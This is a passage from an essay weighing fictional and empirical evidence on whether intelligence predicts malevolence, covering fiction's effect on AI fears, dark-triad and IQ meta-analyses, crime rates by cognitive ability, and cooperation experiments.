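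Baudson links this to an "envious" stereotype, in which people see a group as competent but cold, and suggests that some may even regard the gifted as dangerous. The survey doesn't establish that, because it had no questions about cruelty, dishonesty or wanting to hurt anyone. Its finding fits the stereotype of the awkward genius better than that of the evil genius. Mensa in Germany, a society for people with high IQs, paid for the data collection and helped to write the questions.

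Audiences don't always assume that a villain's goals reflect their true self. Neuroscience News' *Examining Children's and Adults' Reasoning About the Nature of Villains* describes a study by Valerie Umscheid and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They asked 434 children aged four to twelve and 277 adults how heroes and villains felt inside while doing good or bad things, whether the characters' true selves could change, and what an all-knowing machine would find if it examined them. According to Dau, the children saw pictures that included Captain Hook stealing a toy at a playground and Jafar sharing a cookie. Children and adults both judged villains' true selves to be far worse than heroes'. But they more often said that a villain was good inside than that a hero was bad inside.

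Some viewers think even Ursula from *The Little Mermaid* is better than her behaviour suggests, perhaps partly because they like her. The Association for Psychological Science's *From Voldemort to Vader, Science Says We Prefer Fictional Villains* reports research in which people warmed to villains who resembled them, although a similar person in real life would have repelled them. A bookish viewer might therefore enjoy a bookish villain without concluding anything about bookish people.

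### Can a story be evidence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thinks nobody should draw such conclusions from fiction. He first named the mistake in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, and set out the argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he tried to discuss advanced AI, people kept bringing up *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Most treated the films less as forecasts than as history from another planet, as if a clever machine had already started a war there and might do so here.

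Yudkowsky objects partly because storytellers select for entertainment. He quotes Bostrom's remark that a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning or successors wouldn't be much fun to watch, however probable the event. But he thinks correcting for that bias isn't enough, because a story doesn't assign probabilities to its events. A forecaster can say "I don't know", but a novelist has to decide what the hero is carrying and which door he goes through. This makes stories extremely specific. Yudkowsky estimates that it would take about 100 bits of information to pick out the scenario in *The Matrix*. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so the scenario is one of roughly 2¹⁰⁰, and people who start by asking whether it will happen have skipped nearly all the work of finding out which possibilities deserve attention.

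An observation supports a claim only if it would be less likely if the claim were false. Novelists would write characters like Moriarty whether or not clever people tended to be malevolent, because thrillers need strong opponents. Moriarty is therefore almost no evidence that intelligence predicts malevolence, and a hundred more masterminds created for the same reason would add little.

Wei Dai's reply, *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight* (2010), accepts that fiction provides little evidence but argues that it can provide insight, mainly by suggesting a hypothesis that the reader had never considered and should take seriously. A perfect reasoner would already have thought of every hypothesis, but people haven't, so a story can improve their thinking without giving them any information about real events. One commenter compared fiction to thought experiments in physics, which are also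 made up. Another objected that in a sane world people would get their ideas about the future from serious analysis instead of from whatever made an entertaining plot.

Dai's reply seems right, and it supports the possibility claim a little. A reader who assumed that great intellect must bring kindness may find Lecter convincing and start to doubt that assumption. But being easy to imagine is weak evidence that something is possible, since readers also find Wells's invisible man easy to imagine, and no one has made a person invisible.

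Stories can also convey real experience. Tim O'Brien fought in Vietnam, and in *The Things They Carried* (1990) he tells some of the same incidents several times with different details, to convey what the war was like without committing to one version of it. Thomas Harris has said that he based Lecter partly on an elegant, perceptive doctor he met in a Mexican prison, who turned out to be a convicted murderer. The evidence in such cases is the experience behind the book, and it is only as reliable as the author's account. Harris's encounter with the doctor supports the claim that an intelligent person can be malevolent, but not the claim that intelligence predicts malevolence.

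### How far does fiction change beliefs?

Stories shift opinions, though usually not by much. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) combined 37 studies of whether people's beliefs move towards those in a narrative they have just read or watched, and found an average correlation of 0.17. Many of these narratives were about health or social issues, and some were factual.

For *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons, but people who already worry about them may choose those films. Mentioning the films in the survey questions mainly affected the answers of the heaviest viewers.

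For *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined roughly 300 works about AI and sorted their themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live longer, free them from work, satisfy their desires and give them power over others. They fear that it will take away their humanity, make them obsolete, alienate them from one another and rise up against them. Only the last fear requires a machine that turns on people, and even that machine may not want them to suffer.

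Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then presented these eight ideas to a representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. Only two, AI making life easier and AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. This sounds like the influence of films, but the survey couldn't separate the effect of films from that of news, advertising or conversations at work.

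In more recent experiments that could identify cause and effect, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI, rather than fiction, to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read that AI might cause a catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but stayed just as worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. Short texts can therefore change how dangerous people think AI is, at least for the length of a survey.

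None of these studies directly tested how the evil genius affects audiences. A direct test would have one group watch a brilliant villain and another watch an equally cruel but dim one, then ask both how far they would trust a clever stranger. It is reasonable to suspect that fiction has made people warier of intelligence, but the evidence is indirect, and the acquaintance ratings that Landy and colleagues collected suggest that any such wariness doesn't extend to the clever people they know.

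## Do intelligent people have darker personalities?

Psychologists have tested whether intelligence predicts malevolence by giving the same people an intelligence test and a measure of unpleasant personality. Most of this research uses the dark triad, a term that dates from 2002. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* (2025) defines the three traits. Psychopathic people are callous and reckless, break social rules and feel no remorse. Machiavellian people are cynical, emotionally cold and willing to exploit others. Narcissistic people are arrogant and feel entitled to special treatment. Someone who scores high on one trait tends to score high on the others, but the overlap is far from complete.

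None of these definitions requires wanting others to suffer. Some researchers add everyday sadism, the enjoyment of other people's pain, as a fourth trait. It is closer to malevolence than any of the original three, but far fewer studies have compared it with intelligence.

### How researchers measure the traits

The easiest method is to ask people about themselves. *Evil geniuses?* (Dolan, 2018) quotes a typical Machiavellianism item: "It's wise to keep track of information that you can use against people later." Bate, Boduszek and colleagues (2014) measured psychopathy with a 26-statement questionnaire in *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*. Sixteen statements are about being selfish, uncaring and manipulative, and ten are about impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Respondents rate each one from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly".

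Prison researchers usually prefer the Psychopathy Checklist, which doesn't rely on the prisoner's honesty. *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* (Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A rater interviews the prisoner, reads his institutional records and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, for a total of up to 40. A score of 30 or more conventionally counts as psychopathy. Fewer than 1% of the general population would reach it, compared with 15–25% of prisoners. When two raters in this research group scored the same prisoners independently, their scores agreed almost perfectly.

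The 20 items cover charm and lying, lack of feeling, an impulsive way of life and a history of bad behaviour, so two people with the same total score can be quite different.

### Two rival hypotheses

The belief that psychopaths are clever owes much to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) described many psychopaths from his own practice. He thought they were "usually more clever than the average person". *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020) points out that "good intelligence" was only one of 16 features on his list, and that later researchers have doubted whether his patients were typical.

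*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) sets out two opposing predictions. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that highly intelligent people are more likely to have exploitative personalities. People who treat others badly usually lose friends and jobs, but intelligence may help them avoid these losses. A clever cheat can choose victims who are unlikely to find out, or talk his way out of trouble if they do. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people are more likely to have exploitative personalities, because they struggle to get ahead by respectable means and turn to manipulation instead.

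Both stories are plausible, so it makes sense to look at the data. They predict correlations with opposite signs, but each could be true of different people. In that case, a correlation near zero would hide two real effects.

### What the combined studies found

O'Boyle and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and usually gives larger ones more weight. Their 48 samples included 10,313 people, nearly all from the United States and Canada. They left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children because the dark triad was meant to describe ordinary adults. The average correlations with intelligence lay between −0.05 and 0.03, and none differed reliably from zero. They concluded that people with these traits are, on average, neither especially intelligent nor especially unintelligent.

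*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2021) covers 143 studies, all with reasonably reliable tests of both personality and intelligence. It includes prisoners and patients, which made far more evidence on psychopathy available.

| Trait | Average correlation with intelligence | 95% confidence interval | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −0.075 | −0.100 to −0.050 | 34,253 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.024 | −0.022 to 0.069 | 1,901 |
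| Narcissism | 0.025 | −0.013 to 0.063 | 2,634 |

Intelligence has a slight negative correlation with psychopathy, and the sample is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. For Machiavellianism and narcissism, the intervals around the average correlations easily include zero. Those two averages come from about fifteen studies each, and Michels used a method that describes those particular studies rather than people in general. The evidence that Machiavellian people are no more intelligent than others is therefore much weaker than the evidence about psychopathy.

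Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, found almost the same figure for psychopathy, −0.07, from 105 correlations. They also found that intelligence correlated with two psychiatric diagnoses that depend more on behaviour, at −0.13 with antisocial personality disorder, a lasting pattern of violating other people's rights, and at −0.11 with conduct disorder, its counterpart in children and teenagers. The meta-analyses share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Michels took 43 studies directly from the two earlier reviews.

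Michels notes that narcissistic people rate their own intelligence highly and want others to notice it, but they don't do better on IQ tests. People who take them at their word could easily come to believe in the evil genius.

Results vary between studies more than chance can explain. In the psychopathy studies that Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues collected, real differences between studies accounted for about 83% of the variation in results. They found a correlation of −0.19 in samples of women and only −0.03 in samples of men, a difference they had not expected and could not confidently explain. An average of −0.07 is a fair summary of the literature, but the correlation in a particular school or prison will probably differ.

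Selective publication probably doesn't explain the small averages. Journals tend to favour striking results, which would push the averages away from zero. Neither review found signs of selective publication for psychopathy, and Michels points out that hardly any of the studies were mainly about the link with intelligence.

### Charm and impulsiveness

The average for psychopathy combines parts that relate differently to intelligence. The table shows what Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found for the four groups of items on the checklist, using both full IQ tests and tests of verbal ability alone. An asterisk marks results that chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

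| Group of items | What they cover | Correlation with full IQ | Correlation with verbal IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation | 0.14* | −0.03 |
| Affective | Callousness, shallow feelings, lack of remorse | −0.16* | −0.18* |
| Lifestyle | Impulsiveness, irresponsibility, thrill-seeking | −0.05 | −0.19* |
| Antisocial | Poor self-control, early behaviour problems, varied crimes | −0.12 | −0.18* |

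Few studies report results at this level of detail, so the individual numbers are uncertain. The broad pattern is better supported, because a single factor combining the lifestyle and antisocial items correlates negatively with intelligence in both large reviews.

The way the checklist is scored partly explains this. A long and varied criminal record raises a person's score, and people with lower IQs are somewhat more likely to have one. Impulsiveness also raises it, and impulsive people tend to do worse on intelligence tests. Among the 811 imprisoned men whom Rodriguez and colleagues tested, those with higher antisocial scores were worse at tasks that required them to suppress an automatic response. The checklist also adds points for a lack of long-term plans. Moriarty would score lower on these items because he spends years building an organisation and almost never gets caught.

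Charm and manipulation don't have this built-in connection with failure. Michels found no relation between them and intelligence, and neither did Kavish and colleagues, whose small positive correlation in the table is barely statistically significant. However, Rodriguez and colleagues found that more manipulative prisoners were better at producing words that begin with a given letter. They suggest that this fluency may help someone impress people by talking a lot. Alternatively, interviewers may give fluent prisoners higher scores because they seem more glib.

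The people most inclined to manipulate others seem, if anything, slightly worse at reading them. In *Cold hearts and dark minds* (2025), a meta-analysis of empathy, skill at working out what others think and feel correlated at −0.23 with psychopathy and −0.09 with Machiavellianism. Michels makes a similar point about the whole triad, that successful manipulation may well require intelligence, but people who try it don't necessarily have enough.

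Callousness matters most for the question of evil goals, because someone who feels nothing for others has one less reason not to hurt them. It correlates negatively with intelligence in the table. Many studies combine the callousness and charm items into one factor, which hides both correlations because they cancel out. The combined factor has almost no relation to intelligence (0.01).

### What the correlation means for someone with an IQ of 145

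Michels's correlation of −0.075 accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in psychopathy between people. We can estimate what it implies for a very intelligent person if we assume that psychopathy scores follow a bell curve and change linearly with IQ.

An IQ of 145 is 45 points, or three standard deviations, above average. Multiplying 3 by the correlation of −0.075 gives an expected psychopathy score 0.23 standard deviations below average (using the unrounded correlation). People with this IQ vary around that score almost as much as the general population varies around its average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.075²) = 0.997. The most psychopathic 1% of the population score at least 2.33 standard deviations above average. To be among them, a person with an IQ of 145 would have to exceed their expected score by (2.33 + 0.23) ÷ 0.997 = 2.56 standard deviations, and the chance of that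 is about 0.5%.

| IQ | Expected psychopathy, in standard deviations | Chance of being above average | Chance of being in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | +0.15 | 56% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 130 | −0.15 | 44% | 0.7% |
| 145 | −0.23 | 41% | 0.5% |

In a city of a million people, about 1,350 have an IQ of at least 145. If intelligence and psychopathy were unrelated, thirteen or fourteen of them would be among the city's 10,000 most psychopathic residents. With Michels's correlation, about seven would be. The city would therefore still have a few highly intelligent psychopathic people, but far too few to justify suspecting its most intelligent residents in general.

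For Machiavellianism and narcissism, the same calculation gives about a 1.2% chance of being in the top 1%, up from 1%. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero, so even this small increase may not exist.

These figures are least trustworthy at the extremes. Most people outside prison have very low psychopathy scores and a few have high ones, so the scores don't follow a bell curve. The figures also rest on the assumption that the relationship is a straight line. Michels could check this in 966 people whose individual scores were available, and found that curved lines fitted hardly better. But their average IQ was 93, so very few of them can have had an IQ near 145.

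### Results that fit less well

Those 966 people came from seven studies. Most of the studies had correlations of around −0.1 when Michels analysed them separately, but the pooled scores had a correlation of −0.32, which is puzzling. If the correlation were that strong in the general population, someone with an IQ of 145 would have only a roughly one in 4,000 chance of being in the most psychopathic 1%.

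One possible explanation is range restriction. If nearly everyone in a prison sample scores high on psychopathy, the scores vary too little to show a relation with IQ clearly, and pooling different samples restores some of the variation. In that case the usual averages are too close to zero. But Michels mentions an earlier study that corrected for range restriction and got much the same result as before.

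Pooling can also create a correlation. For example, if inmates of a youth prison averaged 30 on the checklist and had an average IQ of 85, while patients at an adult clinic averaged 20 and had an average IQ of 100, the combined data would show a negative correlation even if intelligence were unrelated to psychopathy within each institution. Michels also had to convert scores from different tests to a common scale. The average from more than a hundred studies is probably the better guide, as Michels concludes, but the pooled result is a reason not to treat −0.075 as exact.

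Other studies have found negative correlations of similar strength. To test the popular image of Hannibal Lecter, researchers examined 840 cases from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, a large American study of psychiatric patients. Verbal IQ correlated at −0.25 with total psychopathy scores and was negatively related to eight of the twelve items on a short form of the psychopathy checklist. However, verbal IQ was more closely related to social class than to psychopathy, and psychiatric patients may differ from other people in ways that affect both verbal IQ and psychopathy.

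Kavish and colleagues used data on boys from a working-class part of London who took vocabulary and pattern-completion tests at the age of eight. Forty years later, interviewers assessed 292 of them for psychopathy. Those with lower childhood scores tended to have slightly more callous, impulsive and antisocial traits, and their family's social position didn't explain the link. Most of the coefficients were around −0.2. Because the tests came first, later crime and drinking can't have caused the low scores. Something earlier, such as poor health or a chaotic home, could still have affected both the scores and the traits.

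The most relevant result for malevolence comes from Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and tools on reasoning. In *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) found in 701 people that IQ correlated at −0.24 with sadism, −0.20 with narcissism and −0.02 with Machiavellianism. Their "triad" replaces psychopathy with sadism. They were unsure why their results were stronger than those of the meta-analyses by O'Boyle and colleagues and by Michels. The results do differ for narcissism, but those meta-analyses didn't examine sadism. If the sadism figure holds up in other samples, a person with an IQ of 130 would have about a 0.2% chance of being among the most sadistic 1%. One sample is too little to rely on, but this one doesn't support the idea that clever people enjoy cruelty more.

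Machiavellianism is the dark trait most likely to support the evil genius hypothesis. Christopher Kowalski and colleagues tested 128 Polish high-school students and found that the more Machiavellian ones tended to have higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Kowalski told Dolan that earlier studies may have missed this link because they mostly measured crystallised intelligence, which depends on learned knowledge such as vocabulary. Michels found no meaningful difference between verbal and non-verbal tests, which counts against that explanation. Kowalski was cautious about his team's finding because the sample was small and the students were brighter than average.

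O'Boyle and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern, with Machiavellianism correlating with intelligence at 0.08 in their student samples and −0.04 in other adults. Perhaps manipulation appeals to clever young people competing for grades and status, though the difference could also reflect which tests the students took.

Blain, Kent and colleagues (2025) also found a positive link in a more elaborate study, *Constructs across a hierarchical, dimensional model of psychopathology show differential associations*. They studied 337 people from the Minneapolis area and 316 others, mainly patients with a history of psychosis and their close relatives. They used a statistical model to separate a general tendency towards mental-health problems from more specific traits, including a Machiavellian factor that consisted largely of manipulativeness and deceit. People who scored higher on this factor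 tended to have higher general cognitive ability, with coefficients of 0.15 in the Minneapolis sample and 0.31 in the other.

These coefficients apply to Machiavellianism after the model removes general mental-health problems, but actual manipulative people can have those problems too. Among the patients and relatives, the general tendency toward such problems was associated with lower ability (−0.30), which would offset part of the advantage. Blain and colleagues found no detectable relation between callous aggression and ability in the Minneapolis sample. Their results are compatible with clever people being slightly more willing to manipulate others, but provide no evidence that they are more brutal.

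Two other recent studies compared people at opposite ends of the psychopathy scale. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (2026), 178 prisoners with high psychopathy scores had an average IQ of 100.0, and 289 with low scores averaged 98.6. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The prisoners came from the same research network as those in the study by Rodriguez and colleagues, so many of the men may have taken part in that study too. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (2025) studied people outside prison who scored above the 95th percentile on a psychopathy questionnaire. Their fluid intelligence scores were 0.20 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, equivalent to three IQ points. They were also younger and less educated.

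### Who and what the studies miss

Many psychopathy studies take place in prisons. If clever psychopaths avoid getting caught or never break the law, these samples will contain too few of them. The community study partly addresses this objection, since its participants were free and the most psychopathic of them still weren't unusually bright. University samples leave out most people with low scores on ability tests, and they are often tiny. Bate and colleagues found no significant link between intelligence and psychopathy in 50 undergraduates, but with so few people, a measured correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.39.

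Self-report is another problem. A manipulative person has no obvious reason to answer a questionnaire about manipulation honestly, and a clever one may be better at seeing which answers look bad. This could hide a positive relation between intelligence and dark traits, or make a weak negative one look stronger. The Psychopathy Checklist reduces the problem by using records and a trained rater, and its average correlation with intelligence is still slightly negative. But records only contain what somebody discovered. O'Boyle and colleagues recommend also asking people who know the subject, since the subject would have less control over their answers.

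All this research includes few very intelligent people. A random sample of 34,253 people, the size of Michels's, would include only about 46 with an IQ of 145 or more, and Michels's sample probably has fewer because it includes so many prisoners. These studies therefore can't rule out a sharp rise in psychopathy among the exceptionally gifted. One of the few findings about the upper range suggests the opposite pattern. *Highly intelligent grandiose narcissists are less prone to narcissistic rivalry* (Hedrih, 2023) reports an Australian study in which narcissists with IQs above about 115 or 120 showed less of the hostile, competitive side of narcissism. But that threshold is modest, since around one person in eight has an IQ of at least 117.

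Finally, personality traits are different from final goals. Dark triad scores combine attitudes, habits and past behaviour, and people with the same score can want very different things. Someone who flatters and misleads a committee to get money for a children's hospital could agree with many Machiavellian statements. Answers to questions about values can also be ambiguous. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies in which people with higher cognitive ability endorsed all the measured moral values less strongly. They may care less about others, or may only be warier of sweeping moral statements, but neither would mean that they want anyone to be hurt.

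## Do intelligent people behave worse?

Court records and experiments with money show what people do, so they avoid some of the problems with asking people to describe their own character. The best court evidence comes from the Nordic countries, which have long given most young men an ability test as part of military conscription. Researchers can match each man's score to his criminal record.

### Crime from the bottom of the IQ range to the top

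*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) is the largest of these studies, covering 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. It matches their test scores from around the age of 18 with their convictions for violent crime up to 2009, when the youngest were 34. The violent crimes range from threats and assault to robbery and homicide, but exclude sexual offences. The test scores run from 1 to 9, with 5 as the average. One point is worth about 7.5 IQ points, and the top score covers everyone with an IQ above roughly 126.

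Of the men who grew up with a full brother, 6.6% had at least one violent conviction. The table shows estimates of how the risk varied with ability, based on that average and the slope Frisell and colleagues found. The real rates at both ends of the ability range were slightly lower than their model predicts.

| Test score | Approximate IQ | Estimated share with a violent conviction |
|---|---|---|
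| 1 | 70 | 21% |
| 3 | 85 | 11% |
| 5 | 100 | 6% |
| 7 | 115 | 2.5% |
| 9 | 130 | 1% |

Men at the bottom were therefore about twenty times as likely as men at the top to have been convicted of a violent crime. The pattern also holds for homicide. Men convicted of it had an average score of 3.6, equivalent to an IQ of about 90, while men with no violent convictions averaged 5.2.

In *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015) found a mostly steady decline in offending as intelligence rose among Finnish men born in 1987. Men in the three lowest of nine ability categories were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as men in the three highest, according to a passage from the study quoted in Thompson's *Dull minds and criminal acts* (2015). The Swedish estimates, grouped the same way, give a ratio of about seven,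 but they cover only violent crime, which tends to be more strongly linked to intelligence.

Stewart-Williams points out in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* that, in the Finnish data, the men with the lowest scores often offended slightly less than those one step up, and that the decline in offending levels off or even reverses slightly at the top. But Schwartz told Quartz for *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes* that crime in the top range was still "much, much lower" than among people with very low scores. In Sweden, the rate of violent convictions fell all the way to the top category.

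The Finnish study includes 21,513 of the roughly 30,000 boys born in Finland that year. It leaves out men who avoided or failed to complete military service, and they probably include many of the least able. Neither study covers women.

Most other research also links lower intelligence with worse behavior. *Intelligence and Crime* reports that offenders typically score 8 to 10 IQ points lower than other people, and that the correlation between intelligence and offending is about −0.20. That is nearly three times as strong as the average correlation between intelligence and psychopathy, but still too weak to be used to predict much about a particular person.

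### Why do clever men have cleaner records?

Intelligent offenders may be better at avoiding the police. A man's chance of having a record is his chance of offending multiplied by his chance of getting caught if he does, so a difference in either could produce the pattern. Frisell and colleagues think differences in getting caught explain part of it, since less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify and may do worse under questioning.

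The difference in offenders' chances of conviction would have to be very large to explain the whole pattern, however. About 21% of the Swedish men in the lowest intelligence category had a violent conviction. If violent offending had been just as common among men in the highest category, at least 21% of them would have been offenders, and the courts would have convicted fewer than one in twenty of those offenders over decades.

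Surveys that ask people about their own offences provide a more direct check. *Initiation into crime* (Galloway and Pudney, 2011) describes a New Zealand study in which Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva compared young offenders known to the police with others who admitted to similar offences but had not been caught. The two groups had about the same average IQ, and both scored lower than young people who had not offended. *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* cites a systematic review that found the link between intelligence and delinquency in both self-reports and official records.

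Clever people may also have more to lose from crime. Galloway and Pudney built an economic model in which a teenager weighs the profits of crime against the penalty and the damage to his future earnings. Ability makes education and a clean record worth more, so an able teenager usually has a stronger reason to stay honest. Everyone in the model has the same tastes, so able teenagers are no kinder than the others, but they still tend to commit fewer crimes because their legal options are better.

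The model implies that crime is more attractive to clever teenagers if they know they are unlikely to get caught. Their skill at escaping detection keeps some of their crimes out of the records, but it also gives them a reason to commit more, which could weaken or even reverse the link between low ability and crime.

Galloway and Pudney examined Norwegian men born between 1977 and 1981, around a quarter of whom faced a criminal charge between the ages of 15 and 23. At the peak age, the risk of a first charge was 6 to 17 times higher in the lowest ability group than in the highest, depending on the type of crime. After they allowed for family circumstances such as divorce and parents' education and employment, the ratio was still 9.3 for serious theft, 7.7 for violence and 4.7 for alcohol offences. They left out economic offences, including some white-collar crime, where one would most expect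 to find intelligent offenders.

Family background seems to matter more in the Swedish data, which allow a comparison of brothers. Among full brothers, the one with the lower score was still more likely to have a violent conviction, but the slope was about half as steep (−0.10 instead of −0.19). Frisell and colleagues calculated that test errors alone would weaken the slope within families to between −0.14 and −0.17. Something that brothers share, perhaps how their parents raised them, probably accounts for the rest of the drop.

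The remaining explanation is that intelligent people are less impulsive. Stewart-Williams lists better self-control and more attention to long-term consequences among the likely reasons for their lower crime rates. This is plausible for a punch thrown in anger, which brings no income and can end a career. But Frisell and colleagues note that brothers probably resemble each other in impulsiveness about as much as they do in intelligence, so comparing brothers can't separate the effects of the two traits.

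All of these explanations could be partly right, and none requires intelligent people to have better final goals. A man who would happily hurt a colleague but holds back to keep his job has the same clean criminal record as a man who would never consider it.

### Offenders with very high IQs

The conscript studies provide little evidence about genius. If the Finnish sample followed the usual bell curve, about 860 men would be in its top category, and only about 30 of them would have an IQ of 145 or more. For *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson collected questionnaires from 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7. Most belonged to a society for the top 0.1% by IQ, and the others came from elite universities and from prisons in the United States and Britain. He compared them with 756 people whose average IQ was 115.4. The questionnaire covered 72 offences, from abusing privileges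 at work to homicide.

The high-IQ group was more likely to admit to 50 of the 72 offences. According to Quartz, these included minor ones such as trespassing and copying protected works, but also arson, fraud and kidnapping. On Oleson's trend line, roughly half of people with an IQ near 100 admit to white-collar crime, and the share rises by about three percentage points for every ten points of IQ. His list of white-collar crimes includes forging a signature and misreporting on a tax form, which many otherwise honest people have done.

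These results are the best evidence that highly intelligent people might behave worse, but the comparison has serious problems. Only the high-IQ group included prisoners, and the two groups answered seven years apart, in 1997 and 2004. Oleson estimated some IQ scores from education, occupation or other indirect information. People who join a society for the exceptionally intelligent may also differ from equally intelligent people who don't. The comparison group was well above average in intelligence, so the study can't show that very intelligent people offend more than people of average or low intelligence.

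Some of the confessions are also hard to believe or check. One man claimed responsibility for more than a dozen unsolved murders. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) found that, among offenders, those with higher IQs tended to report more homicides, robberies and kidnappings over their lifetimes. Very few people commit such crimes, so one or two extreme answers could produce this result.

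Oleson and Chappell also found that the high-IQ group reported more arrests for violent crimes but fewer convictions. This fits the idea that very clever offenders are good at escaping punishment, though Moffitt and Silva found no sign of this among ordinary teenagers. Perhaps intelligence helps offenders avoid conviction more than it helps them avoid arrest.

The 44 people Oleson interviewed don't sound much like Moriarty. In *High-IQ Crime*, Oleson quotes a management consultant who lost his job and robbed his first bank at 43, after what he called "a feasibility study". He wanted money, and had little to lose once his career was over. The police caught him at his third bank, which he had already decided would be his last. Other interviewees had felt isolated since school, or trusted their own judgement of right and wrong as much as the law. Oleson suggests that very high intelligence may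 weaken people's ties to family, work and shared rules, although other researchers have found nothing unusual about gifted people's social skills.

Oleson regards his findings as preliminary. They make it reasonable to suspect that the association between higher intelligence and less crime weakens among the most intelligent people, and the slight upturn in the Finnish data also suggests this. A convincing test would need a large sample of exceptionally intelligent people not recruited through a club or a prison.

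### Why foresight helps people cooperate

Most bad behaviour is legal, so crime figures don't include it. Economists have used a game called the prisoner's dilemma to study one common kind, taking advantage of someone who trusts you. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows what one player earns, using typical numbers.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
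|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

If the game lasts one round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the partner does. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game can change the best choice. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player defects, and then defects in every later round. If there is a 75% chance of another round each time, the game lasts four rounds on average. A player who always cooperates gets 3 per round, for an expected total of 12. One who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 8. If the chance of another round is only 25%, the game lasts 1⅓ rounds on average, and cooperating earns 4 while defecting earns about 5.3. With these payoffs, cooperating earns more when another round is more likely than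 not, but a player has to consider the later rounds to notice this.

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. Universities with high scores differ in many other ways, such as how rich their students are, so this doesn't prove that intelligence was responsible. Jones thinks it was, because intelligent players tend to be more patient and quicker to work out what kind of game they are in.

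Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) compared groups more carefully in a later experiment, *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They divided people into groups with higher and lower intelligence that were otherwise very similar, and had the members of each group play repeated games with each other. An earlier version of the paper, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), reports that both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first. With experience, the more intelligent groups came to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation declined in the others.

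When Proto and colleagues made another round less likely, the difference in cooperation between the groups disappeared. If intelligent people had cooperated out of kindness, the difference should have remained. They seem instead to have recognized when cooperation benefited them. The researchers also sorted people by agreeableness, the personality trait closest to niceness, and found that it affected cooperation only temporarily.

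Intelligent players can be less pleasant in other conditions. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the more intelligent players put less trust in partners of lower intelligence. In another game, where both players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force their own preferred outcome.

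For a while, experimental evidence also supported the idea that thinking makes people selfish. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak (2012) had four strangers decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each dollar someone contributed cost them fifty cents and benefited the other three. People who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than people who had to wait. Among those who kept to the time limits, the difference was about 15 percentage points. Rand and his colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them greedier.

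In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues published the results of 21 laboratories that had repeated one of these experiments. Among all participants, those who were hurried gave 0.4 percentage points less, a negligible difference. Excluding people who missed the time limit restored the original direction, with hurried participants giving about 10 points more. That comparison is unreliable because two thirds of the hurried participants had missed the limit, and those who answered in time may already have been more generous or more familiar with such games. Even a successful replication would have shown how taking longer to decide affects giving, which is a different question from how intelligence affects it.

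### Leopold and Loeb, Kaczynski and the Nuremberg defendants

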